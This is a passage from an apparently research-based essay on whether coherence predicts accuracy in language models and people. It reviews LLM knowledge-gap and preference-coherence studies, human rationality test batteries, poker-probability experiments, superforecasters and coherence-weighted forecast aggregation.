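In the same experiment, thin knowledge didn't always cause contradictions. The model was tested on 12,718 pairs of neighbouring places, one famous and one obscure. It recognised the border in about 15% of cases when the famous place came first and 14% when the obscure place did. It must therefore have denied at least 71% of the borders in both orders, which is coherent but wrong. A model that knows nothing about a fact can be as coherent as one that knows it well, so contradictions may be most common when its knowledge is partial.

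In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that know a fact also know related facts. They chose questions that a model answered correctly in all 30 attempts, and asked it about eight or so related facts for each. They then showed the model other agents agreeing on a wrong answer or discussing a misleading alternative. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 18% on the questions whose related facts it knew best, and by 29% on those whose related facts it knew worst. Xu and colleagues say that models often know obscure or specialised facts without knowing the related facts as well. However, their score counts correct answers about the related facts, so it measures local knowledge as well as local coherence.

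Dense coverage has a drawback too. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Correct answers rose from 5% for the least popular subjects to 52% for the most popular, but errors based on something the model associates with the subject also rose, from 1% of answers to 14%. Other errors fell from 94% to 34%, so these associations account for about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) gives the example of a model that hasn't learned who directed a film and names a better-known director instead. Coherence checks would miss an error like this if the model made it consistently.

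Models also differ in how they respond to thin coverage of a subject. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared what models could state about 600 entities, measuring each one's popularity by the number of Wikidata entries about it. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the reference facts about the least popular third and 39% about the most popular third, but the share of its statements that were correct rose only from 76% to 79%. For DeepSeek V3.2, that share rose from 51% to 63%. Some models may therefore deal with rare subjects mostly by saying less.

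A small test by an engineer gives some idea of what this means for users. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* (2026) asked four models to work out the total playing time in a season for each of eight sports leagues, five times per run, with web search on. Across models and leagues, more stable answers were usually more accurate. But the five results that fitted this pattern worst all came from two little-known leagues, and in four of those five the answers were more stable than accurate. In some cases the model had repeatedly guessed too many games.

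Together, these studies support a local explanation of where a given model is reliable, but they are weaker evidence about which model to trust. Different models learn from much of the same public text, so they probably have many of the same gaps. If one model learns more than another from any given amount of text, it could be more coherent and more accurate on every subject, even though both do worse on obscure ones.

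### Coherence as a by-product

The by-product view, which some psychologists also support, starts from that possibility. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports research by Timothy Bates suggesting that irrationality might just be another measure of lower intelligence. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West disagree. In *What intelligence tests miss*, they put the correlation between intelligence and performance on many reasoning tasks at only about 0.20 to 0.35.

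Some of the evidence that more capable language models are more coherent comes from studies of their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same relationship between capability and coherence when models chose between real-world tasks. But *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which varied the details of the options, found that GPT-5.4-Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4, by 74.3% to 58.6%, even with reasoning switched on. Because preferences have no correct answers, these studies can test whether capability leads to coherence but not whether coherence makes a model more accurate.

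On questions with right answers, consistency does not always rise with ability. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on clinical questions using different styles of prompt. Gemma 2 was the most consistent on every set of questions but also the least accurate.

*Safetywashing* (2024) argues that better scores on AI safety tests can be a by-product of general ability. It combined ordinary benchmark results into a capabilities score for each model, and found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with general capability or training compute. A developer could therefore appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model. Calibration had a relatively low correlation with capability, though, so a property of a model's probabilities needn't be a by-product of its ability.

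If two models have equal ability, the general view implies that the more coherent one should still be more accurate on other subjects, while the by-product view implies that there should be no difference. Ability might mean a model's score on a good set of benchmarks, or the general factor that accounts for much of the variation in such scores.

If ability is the only link between coherence and accuracy, and the relationships are linear, then

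correlation of coherence with accuracy = (correlation of coherence with ability) × (correlation of accuracy with ability)

Suppose these last two correlations are 0.7 and 0.8. On the by-product view, coherence and accuracy should then correlate at 0.56, which would look impressive if ability hadn't been measured. Controlling for ability would reduce the correlation to zero. If the observed correlation were 0.75 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.44, and coherence would help predict accuracy even after accounting for the ability test.

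The test is harder to interpret when the measure of ability is imperfect. Even if the by-product view is entirely correct, the same calculation leaves a correlation of about 0.20 after controlling for a benchmark score that correlates at only 0.9 with real ability. A small remaining correlation is therefore weak evidence for the general view. Controlling for the score can also remove part of what the general view is about, if the benchmark's questions reward the ability to reason coherently.

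Even if coherence is only a by-product of ability, it could be useful where no ability test exists, as with forecasts about next year's elections. An ordinary benchmark might be a good substitute if ability on familiar questions carries over to new ones, but that is also an assumption. Under the by-product view, coherence is redundant only when a good measure of ability on the subject is already available.

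The three views make the following predictions about comparisons between models. The local and by-product views make the same prediction for models of equal ability, so telling them apart requires looking at the correlations before controlling for ability.

| Question | General view | Local view | By-product view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are models that are more coherent on one subject also more coherent on others? | Yes | Only on closely related subjects | Yes |
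| Does coherence on one subject predict accuracy on others? | Yes | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Does it still do so among models of equal ability? | Yes | No | No |
| Does training a model to be coherent on one subject help on others? | Yes, if the training improves shared skills | No | Only if the training raises general ability |

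## Whether human rationality is one stable trait

The general and by-product views both predict that a system that is coherent on one subject will be coherent on others, while the local view predicts that it mostly won't be. Since the late 1990s, psychologists have tested a similar prediction on people by checking whether those who avoid one reasoning error also avoid others, and whether they still do years later. They have found a modest common competence that lasts at least a decade, but its strength depends heavily on which tests they include. The coherence of people's probabilities, in particular, showed almost no stability in a follow-up after 11 years.

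Most of these studies test whether people who avoid one kind of error also avoid others, such as whether those who give coherent probabilities also ignore money already spent. They don't compare a person's coherence across subjects such as elections and drugs, so they are only indirect evidence on whether coherence carries over from one subject to another.

### How psychologists measure differences between people

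The classic experiments on reasoning errors compare groups. To demonstrate the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes people's preferences, a researcher tells one group how many lives a policy would save and another group how many would be lost. If the groups choose differently, the wording matters, but nobody can tell which individuals it influenced. Berthet (2021) explains in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* that scoring an individual requires giving the same person both versions, with other questions in between, and comparing the answers. Coherence checks on language models use the same design.

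Scores also contain noise, because people misread questions, guess or lose concentration. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Researchers usually estimate it from how well the questions within a test agree with each other, or by giving the test twice. Noise makes scores on each test vary more without adding to what two tests have in common, so

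observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two reasoning tests correlate weakly, the skills might be unrelated or the tests might be unreliable. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 can be expected to correlate at no more than 0.5, even if they measure exactly the same thing.

Many studies of human rationality don't show whether it is one stable trait. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of 41 biases, with 58,808 participants. Of the 78 studies that used several questions per bias, only 14 reported reliability, and only two tested people twice. The reported reliabilities were usually above the conventional minimum of 0.70, although tests of framing and sunk costs repeatedly fell below it. Adding up single questions about many different biases doesn't solve the problem. Berthet cites totals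 from 13 to 15 such questions, with reliabilities of only 0.23 to 0.48.

### Two test batteries

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery (A-DMC) in 2007. The examples below come from the UBC Sauder business school's guide to the test, *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, and from *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020).

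| Task | Example | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | Choose between saving 600 of 1,200 animals for sure and a 75% chance of saving 800. Later, choose again with the outcomes described as losses | The same preference both times |
| Consistency in risk perception | How likely are you to have a car accident while driving next year? How likely is your driving to be accident-free? | Probabilities that fit together |
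| Applying decision rules | Which of five DVD players has the highest average rating? | The right choice |
| Under/overconfidence | Does alcohol cause dehydration, and how sure are you? | Average confidence close to the share of correct answers |
| Recognizing social norms | How many of 100 people your age would say that stealing is sometimes OK? | Ranking behaviours by how many peers actually accept them |
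| Resistance to sunk costs | You have paid $100 towards a $200 ring, and another shop sells the same ring for $90. Where do you buy it? | Buying the cheaper ring and giving up the $100 |

Only two tasks in the battery, framing and consistency in risk perception, measure coherence. Weller, Ceschi and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence*, make the same distinction between tasks that compare a person's answers with each other, such as framing, and tasks that compare them with a correct answer, such as applying decision rules. Framing tests whether preferences are coherent, so only consistency in risk perception tests whether probabilities are.

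The risk task has 20 questions, which form 20 logically related pairs. For example, moving to another province within a year can't be more likely than moving there within five years. Peng, Ren and colleagues gave the battery to 339 people in *The Network Structure of Decision-Making Competence in Chinese Adults* (2020). On average, participants answered 69% of the pairs consistently.

The task's questions range from traffic accidents to moving house, so its reliability is a clue to whether coherence carries over between topics. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) reports a reliability of 0.65. With 20 pairs of questions, this implies an average correlation of only about 0.09 between consistency on one pair and consistency on another. A coherent answer to one pair is therefore a very weak predictor of a coherent answer to the next, although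 the 20 pairs together give a usable score.

The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) is much broader. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published it in 2016 in *The Rationality Quotient*. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the work, Stanovich and West wanted a different kind of test because they regard rationality as distinct from intelligence. The full version has 20 subtests and takes about three hours. A short version with 11 subtests takes most people less than two hours, according to *Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter of the book.

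One subtest measures the gambler's fallacy. In a typical problem, a slot machine pays out one time in ten and a player has just won three times in a row. The chance of winning the next game is still one in ten. Another subtest uses four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule that any card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are the A and the 7, because only an A paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people turn over the 4 instead, which can't disprove the rule.

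Both problems have answers that follow from the information given, so they are close to tests of coherence. But four of the subtests in the short version measure what Stanovich and colleagues call contaminated mindware, meaning false or biased beliefs. A person could hold such beliefs coherently, so an overall CART score mixes coherence with accuracy.

### Do the differences last?

Parker and colleagues followed people recruited at ages 9 to 13 for an American study of drug abuse, some because their fathers had a history of addiction. Of these, 146 took a youth version of the A-DMC at 19 and the adult version at 30. Their overall scores on the two tests correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after controlling for vocabulary and for executive function, which includes planning and self-control. This is fairly strong evidence of a lasting trait, given that the tests were taken 11 years apart and had different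 questions.

The results for the separate tasks vary much more. The reliabilities in the table below come from the larger groups of 416 people who took the youth version and 214 who took the adult version. The highest expected correlation is calculated with the formula above.

| Task | Reliability at 19 and 30 | Highest expected correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
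| Recognizing social norms | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | 0.13, 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Resistance to framing | 0.19, 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Consistency in risk perception | 0.45, 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Under/overconfidence | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.03 |

Scores for applying decision rules were almost as stable as the test's reliability allows. When Parker and colleagues excluded those scores, the correlation between overall scores fell from 0.50 to 0.35. People's responses to framing and sunk costs might also be quite stable, but the youth version of the test measured them too poorly to tell.

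The coherence of people's probability judgments at 19 was almost unrelated to their coherence at 30, with a correlation of 0.07. Low reliability doesn't explain this, because correcting for it raises the correlation only to about 0.13. With 146 people, however, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.09 to 0.23, and correction raises the upper end to 0.43. The youth version also had only five pairs of questions. The study therefore doesn't rule out moderate stability, but it provides no evidence for it.

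The result for overconfidence is also surprising, because the score didn't persist at all over the 11 years even though both of its components did. The score is the gap between people's average confidence and the share of questions they answered correctly. Average confidence at 19 and at 30 correlated at 0.54, and the share of correct answers at 0.45. But people whose confidence matched their knowledge at 19 were no more likely than others to be well matched at 30.

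Even over shorter periods, scores on single tasks change a lot. Berthet reports that when people retook the A-DMC tasks, their first and second scores on each task correlated at only about 0.5. In older people, average performance seems to hold up well. Del Missier, Hansson and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making Competence in Older Adults*, tested people aged 60 to 85 twice, five years apart, and found a small decline in resistance to framing but none in applying decision rules. But the average can stay steady even if individuals' rankings change.

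### One competence or several?

Psychologists use factor analysis to find out whether different reasoning skills have a common source, and researchers have also applied it to language models. The method starts with the correlations between tests and looks for a few hidden dimensions, or factors, that could have produced them. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor. If a single factor accounts for everything the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

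A single factor fits the six tasks well in Parker and colleagues' results at age 30. Applying decision rules loads on that factor at 0.84 and consistency in risk perception at 0.36, so the two should correlate at 0.84 × 0.36 = 0.30. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between the same two tasks in China.

A factor can fit the data well and still explain little of the variation. The share it explains in each test, which is the square of the test's loading, is 71% for applying decision rules but only 13% for consistency in risk perception, and it averages 20% over the six tasks. Judging by the reliabilities, about a third of the variation is noise, so nearly half consists of real differences between people that are specific to one task. The common factor is also largely the ability to follow instructions for choosing between products, which is quite different from what most people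 mean by rationality.

Test batteries that include other biases give less support to a common competence. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, tested 243 students on seven biases. These included anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it, and hindsight bias, in which learning the answer distorts people's memory of how confident they were. All the tests except the one for hindsight had reliabilities above 0.70, but the correlations between the biases were below 0.20. Factor analysis produced two factors, and Teovanović and colleagues doubted that these were robust.

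Stankov (2017), in *Overemphasized "g"*, gives an average correlation of 0.06 between the seven biases, compared with 0.29 between ordinary tests of mental ability. If all the tests in each set had equal loadings, a common factor would account for about 6% of the variation in the biases and 29% in the ability scores. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.70 would raise the average correlation between biases only to about 0.09, so measurement error isn't the main reason it is so low.

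However, most of those biases have little to do with coherence. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people four tests that are closer to it:

- The conjunction fallacy test is a coherence check. After reading a description of Linda that suggests a feminist activist, people choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely than the first, but on average people got only 2.3 of seven such problems right.
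- The stereotype test describes somebody drawn at random from, say, 996 women and 4 men in a way that suggests a man. The proportions make a woman far more likely.
- The card test is like the one in the CART.
- The diagnosis test gives people the frequency of a disease and the accuracy of a test for it, and asks how likely a patient who tests positive is to have it. If 1% of people have skin cancer and the test is right 99.5% of the time, the answer is 67%.

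Scores on the conjunction and stereotype tests correlated at 0.49. Given their reliabilities of 0.69 and 0.46, the highest correlation to expect was about 0.56, so the two tests ranked people almost as similarly as measurement error allowed. This is the best evidence among these studies that a coherence check predicts performance on another test. But both tests tempt people with a stereotype, and the correlation may reflect how well people resist that temptation. The card test, which contains no stereotypes, correlated with the two tests at only 0.29 and 0.19.

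The diagnosis test is more of a problem for the idea of a single trait. People who did better on the other three tests did worse on this one, and other ways of scoring it gave the same pattern. Burgoyne and colleagues accept that this may be evidence against a common rationality, and they left the test out of their factor. Without it, the factor accounted for an average of 39% of the variation in the other three tests, with loadings of 0.86 for the conjunction fallacy, 0.57 for stereotypes and 0.33 for the card test.

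The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. Ceschi and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensions of Decision Making*, point out that earlier studies each included only a few biases, so their factors partly reflected the researchers' theories. Berthet and de Gardelle describe a 2022 experiment in which the evidence for a general competence disappeared when four reliable bias tests were added to the six A-DMC tasks. Even a single named bias can consist of several separate ones. *On a generality of confirmation bias* (2024) used nine measures of the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and found that biases in searching for, weighing and remembering information were largely independent.

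The CART seems to support the opposite conclusion. According to Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017), a reader's summary of the book, a 38-point test of only the probabilistic and scientific reasoning subtests correlates at 0.79 with the rest of the battery. A correlation this high can occur even when single tests correlate fairly weakly, because adding up many scores cancels out much of what is peculiar to each. If 20 tests all correlate with each other at 0.25, the total of any ten correlates at 0.77 with the total of the other ten. A long and varied battery can therefore rank people quite consistently, even though one test from it is a poor guide to any other.

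### How much of it is intelligence?

Intelligence seems to explain more of the scores on a rationality battery when the battery resembles an intelligence test. UBC Sauder lists a correlation of 0.61 between the overall A-DMC score and Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns. Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between their rationality factor and a general factor from ten tests of reasoning, memory and attention, so the two factors share 29% of their variation. A model that treated them as one factor fitted the data significantly worse. In Teovanović and colleagues' study, by contrast, none of the biases correlated with intelligence above 0.25, and Stankov gives an average of 0.17.

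Stanovich and West's range of 0.20 to 0.35 for many reasoning tasks lies between these results. Some biases barely depend on ability. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report, for example, that intelligence has very little relation to myside bias, the tendency to judge arguments by whether they support one's own opinion. Intelligent people can presumably find better arguments for conclusions they already hold.

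Skill with numbers and a willingness to reconsider one's beliefs may explain more of the overlap between bias tests than intelligence does. Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, found a weak common factor in two studies. Numeracy and actively open-minded thinking together explained 61% of the variation in that factor in the first study and 75% in the second. These percentages apply only to the common factor, so most of the variation in any single bias could still have other causes.

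Some of the skills also vary with age in opposite directions. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that older adults do worse than younger ones at applying decision rules but better at ignoring sunk costs. They suggest that following complicated rules depends on the kind of reasoning that declines with age, while experience teaches people to abandon bad investments. If decision-making competence were only a by-product of reasoning ability, both skills should decline with age.

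The 0.33 correlation that remained in the 11-year study after controlling for ability is also evidence against a pure by-product view, though not very strong evidence, because vocabulary and executive function are imperfect measures of ability. The correlation is also for the whole battery, so it can't show that the coherence of probabilities is more than a by-product.

### Consistent choices and household wealth

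Economists have also tested coherence by checking whether a person's choices could all come from the same set of preferences. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman asked 1,182 Dutch adults to make 25 decisions. In each, a participant divided a budget between two accounts, and a fair coin toss determined which account paid out. The prices of the accounts changed with each decision.

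The right division depends on how much risk a person likes, so no single division is a mistake, but two divisions can contradict each other. Suppose the first budget buys at most 100 points in the heads account or 50 in the tails account, and a participant buys 20 heads points and 40 tails points. The second budget buys at most 50 heads points or 100 tails points, and the same participant buys 40 heads points and 20 tails points. Each combination would have cost 80% of the other budget. The participant therefore chose each combination when the other was cheaper, and no stable preference for more money over less can explain both choices.

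Choi and colleagues scored each person by how much the budgets would have to shrink for all such contradictions to disappear. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and the participant in the example scores 0.8. The average was about 0.88. Among people with similar incomes and education, those who scored one standard deviation higher had, on average, 15% to 19% more household wealth.

This is a rare case of a pure coherence measure, with no right answers, predicting something of practical importance outside the laboratory. But wealth is a loose measure of competence, because inheritance and luck affect it too. The experiment was also about dividing money, so it may show only that people who are coherent about money manage it better, as the local view would predict. Causation could also run the other way, since wealthier people may be more coherent because they have had more practice with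 financial choices. Arkes and colleagues' review described how people stopped reversing their preferences after trading had made the reversals expensive.

Evidence about other life outcomes is mixed. UBC Sauder reports a correlation of 0.29 between the A-DMC and a questionnaire about avoiding bad outcomes, from missed flights to bankruptcy. According to Berthet and de Gardelle, however, Erceg and colleagues found no sign that their bias tests predicted scores on the same questionnaire, and personality traits such as conscientiousness predicted those scores better.

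If some of these results do reflect a common trait, it may be low noise in people's judgments. *Decision-making ability, psychopathology, and brain connectivity* found a common factor across several decision tasks in adolescents and young adults, which was reasonably stable over time and rose with IQ. People whose choices were less variable scored higher on it. This fits the shared-process argument, in which random errors on one subject predict errors on another. But the finding gives no reason to expect that people with less variable choices also have fewer false beliefs.

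## Whether coherent people are more accurate on other tasks

Few researchers have compared people's coherence with their accuracy. Early studies mostly found a weak link or none. Later ones found that coherent people tend to be more accurate, even on questions that weren't used to measure their coherence. But the link is modest, and it is clearest between very similar tasks.

### Early studies

In *Coherence, Calibration, and Expertise in Judgmental Probability Forecasting*, Wright, Rowe and colleagues (1994) had 35 students forecast matches at the 1989 World Snooker Championship. The researchers measured coherence in three ways, each testing whether students' probabilities for combinations of results fitted their probabilities for single results. More coherent students tended to pick more winners, with correlations of 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39. Only the two larger correlations were statistically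 significant, since the threshold for a group this small is about 0.33. Wright and colleagues concluded that coherence might not predict accuracy.

Part of the link was probably an artefact. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, point out that the study measured coherence and accuracy from the same judgments. When they replaced the students' answers with random numbers, two of the three coherence checks still correlated with accuracy, at 0.19 and 0.24, because random answers that happen to be close to the truth also tend to be close to coherent. The third check correlated with accuracy at 0.39 for the students' answers and at zero for random numbers, so it is the study's best evidence for a real link. With 35 people, however, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.64.

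Studies of medical experts gave less support. In 2005, Adam and Reyna examined experts' estimates of the risk of sexually transmitted infections. *How generalizable is good judgment* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists their study among those that found weak connections between coherence and accuracy. According to Zhu and colleagues, a 2006 study by Reyna and Lloyd found that doctors with more expertise estimated risks more accurately but were no more coherent. They were just as likely as those with less expertise to rate a general event as less probable than a special case of it.

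The survey of economists by Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer is closer to a test across tasks, because it measured coherence and accuracy from different answers. It asked 125 economists for four probabilities about prostate cancer. To be coherent with the information they received, their estimate of the chance of cancer after a positive test had to be exactly half their estimate of the chance of a positive test for somebody with cancer. Berg and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the economists' estimates of the lifetime risks of getting prostate cancer and of dying from it with the real figures, 17.7% and 2.8%. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.06, with a confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.12, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one.

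Mellers and colleagues suggest that the early studies found so little because they rarely included groups with very different levels of skill. It is hard to tell what predicts accuracy among people who are about equally accurate.

### Poker hands and coloured balls

Zhu and colleagues designed a larger experiment to avoid these problems. They recruited 45 people who had never played poker and 37 amateurs from an online panel, and 186 experts from a forum for professional players. In Texas hold'em, the dealer turns over three shared cards at once, called the flop. Participants estimated how many of 1,000 flops would be of a given type. They had at most a minute for each answer so that they couldn't calculate it or look it up.

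The questions came in sets of three that covered every possibility. For example, the three cards can have one, two or three different suits, and the true chances are about 5%, 55% and 40%. Somebody who answers 200, 500 and 500 out of 1,000 gives probabilities that add up to 120%, so their incoherence is 20 points. Their inaccuracy is the sum of the three errors, 15 + 5 + 10 = 30 points.

One other set of questions was about ranks, and another was about cards in a row. Participants also answered three matching sets about drawing balls from an urn, with colours in place of suits. This gave six subtasks, and Zhu and colleagues correlated coherence on each with accuracy on each of the other five, making 30 correlations in each group. Because the two measures in each correlation came from different answers, a lucky guess or a typing error couldn't affect both.

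Most of the correlations were significantly positive, and none was significantly negative in any group. The last two rows of the table show average correlations for two other measures of coherence.

| | Novices | Amateurs | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45 | 37 | 186 |
| Significantly positive correlations, out of 30 | 25 | 16 | 27 |
| Accuracy and avoiding extension errors | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
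| Accuracy and giving matching card and urn answers | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

The counts are a poor guide to which group had the strongest link, because a correlation must reach about 0.29 to be significant among 45 people but only 0.14 among 186. For the main measure, the average correlation was highest among the novices and lowest among the experts, though the 0.15 gap between them could be due to chance. Together, the counts and the gaps between groups imply averages of at least about 0.27 for novices, 0.19 for amateurs and 0.12 for experts.

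Measures of coherence and accuracy can still overlap when they are based on different answers. If somebody's three estimates add up to 120%, their errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points, because the true chances add up to 100%. A person whose totals are too high on every subtask will be inaccurate on every subtask. The main correlations might mean only that this incoherence carries over from one set of questions to another, not that coherent people know more about the cards.

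The analysis of extension errors is less exposed to this problem. An extension error is a failed consequence check, such as judging three of a kind to be more likely than three different suits, even though three cards of the same rank always have different suits. Zhu and colleagues correlated the number of these errors with accuracy on questions that couldn't contribute to them. The correlations were smaller than 0.25 in every group, and only the experts' differed significantly from zero.

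Poker knowledge doesn't seem to explain the link between coherence and accuracy. The experts were both more coherent and more accurate than the others, but the link also existed among people who had never played. Controlling for recent poker experience or for scores on a test about gambling fallacies lowered the average correlations by no more than about 0.03. Zhu and colleagues think mental capacity or motivation is the more likely cause. They measured neither, so their experiment doesn't show whether coherence predicts accuracy among people of equal ability.

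The experiment also provides little evidence about distant subjects, because the card and urn tasks were the same problem in different words. The urn held 52 balls that matched the 52 cards, and every question had the same answer in both versions. Most participants noticed that the two tasks were identical or very similar, including 93% of the experts. Somebody who is coherent about card suits and accurate about coloured balls has applied a skill to a reworded problem, which is much easier than applying it to a different subject such as medicine.

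### How a small mental sample could produce the link

To explain their results, Zhu and colleagues used a model in which people estimate a probability by imagining or remembering a few cases. If *N* is the number of cases and *M* is the number in which the event happens, the estimate is

estimate = (*M* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards 50%, which is sensible when there is little evidence. Someone who imagines a single flop and doesn't see three cards of the same suit will estimate the chance at 1/3 rather than zero. If people draw a new sample for each question, their average answers about suits are as follows.

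| Suits in the flop | True chance | Average estimate from 1 case | Average estimate from 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 35% | 12.5% |
| Two | 55% | 52% | 54% |
| Three | 40% | 47% | 42% |
| Total | 100% | 133% | 108% |

Larger samples make people both more accurate and more coherent, so accuracy and coherence go together in any group whose members draw samples of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in their data by assuming that 90% of experts and 30% of novices and amateurs draw ten cases, and that everyone else draws one.

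They then applied the model to the earlier studies, with the same settings as for the poker experts. For the economists it predicted a correlation of only 0.09. If the true correlation were that small, a survey of 125 people would find a significant one about 21% of the time, so the null result is compatible with a real link. But such a link would be weak. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the differences in accuracy, and detecting it reliably would take a survey of more than 1,000 economists. It would be almost useless for deciding which economist to believe.

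For the snooker forecasts, the model predicted correlations of 0.55, 0.42 and 0.52, but the actual correlations were 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39. It may have overshot partly because everyone in the model samples from the true probabilities. The simulated people differ in how noisy their judgments are, but none is mistaken about which player is better. The model is in effect the shared-process argument without systematic errors. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that differences in people's information could weaken the link between coherence and accuracy in real life. They also explain that training could make doctors more accurate without making them more coherent if it corrected the probabilities they sample from but left the number of samples unchanged.

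### Superforecasters on probability puzzles

Mellers and colleagues instead chose very accurate people and tested their coherence. Thousands of people forecast political events in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and each year the organisers named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. Two surveys compared the superforecasters with regular forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates who had no forecasting experience.

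The second survey included five puzzles that require Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In one of them, 10 out of 1,000 engine parts have a crack. A screening device detects nine of these but wrongly flags 10 of the 990 sound parts. The chance that a flagged part has a crack is therefore 9 out of 19, or 47%. The table shows the percentage of each group who came within one percentage point of the right answer.

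| Puzzle | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine parts | 46 | 19 | 6 |
| Die and urns | 34 | 13 | 5 |
| Breast cancer test | 40 | 18 | 11 |
| Cookie jars | 55 | 28 | 28 |
| HIV test | 78 | 49 | 44 |

These puzzles have nothing to do with politics, so the result is some evidence that accuracy on one subject goes with coherence on another. But Mellers and colleagues did not control for other differences between the groups. All the superforecasters had a degree and about two thirds had a postgraduate one, while the undergraduates had none yet. Some superforecasters had studied probability or statistics. The superforecasters also worked in teams, while the regular forecasters worked alone and had been given no training in probability by the tournament. Superforecasters scored higher than the average forecaster on intelligence tests, too.

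The pattern of mistakes suggests that training matters. Superforecasters who got a puzzle wrong were usually about as far from the answer as other people who got it wrong. If they had better intuitions about probability in general, their wrong answers should have been closer to the right one. It seems more likely that a larger share of them knew and applied Bayes' rule.

The surveys also measured two other aspects of judgment. Consistency meant giving a narrow range of possible meanings to phrases such as "almost impossible", and discrimination meant placing "almost impossible" and "almost certain" far apart. Coherence correlated with these two measures at only 0.08 to 0.25. The highest correlation among the three, 0.39, was between consistency and discrimination.

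A composite of all three measures was more strongly related to being a superforecaster, at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Mellers and colleagues estimate that these figures would rise to 0.73 and 0.84 if the composites were perfectly reliable. That correction treats everything the measures do not share as noise, so the corrected figures are too high if coherence and consistency are partly separate skills. Neither composite shows how much coherence contributes on its own.

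A coherence test can also be a poor way to find accurate people, even if accurate people tend to be coherent. Suppose 2% of forecasters are superforecasters and the other 98% do as well on the engine puzzle as the regular forecasters in the survey. By Bayes' rule, solving the puzzle raises the chance that someone is a superforecaster from 2% to only about 5%.

### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

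A more practical test is whether coherence can improve a group forecast. The usual way to combine forecasts is a simple average, which counts everyone equally. Coherence weighting gives more weight to people whose judgments are more coherent. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. They also adjusted each person's probabilities to make them coherent before averaging, so weighting accounts for only part of this gain.

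Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data from these experiments in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. In the experiments, 58 students judged statements on 60 general-knowledge topics. For one topic, students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two. The following invented answers show how weighting works.

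| Judge | Armstrong | Aldrin | Either | Armstrong after repair | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 100% | 90% | 1 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.18 |
| C | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

Each judge's weight is *e*^(−10*d*), where *d* is the distance between the judge's three probabilities and the nearest coherent set, which is 0.17 for judge B. Averaging the repaired answers of A and B with equal weights gives Armstrong 70%, and coherence weighting raises this to 84%. Adding C lowers the weighted average to 45%, slightly below the unweighted 47%, because C is coherent but certain of the wrong answer.

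Collins and colleagues repaired all the answers before comparing the two kinds of average. The repair removed the errors that incoherence causes directly, which were still present in the poker study. Any remaining gain from weighting must come from coherent people's repaired answers being closer to the truth.

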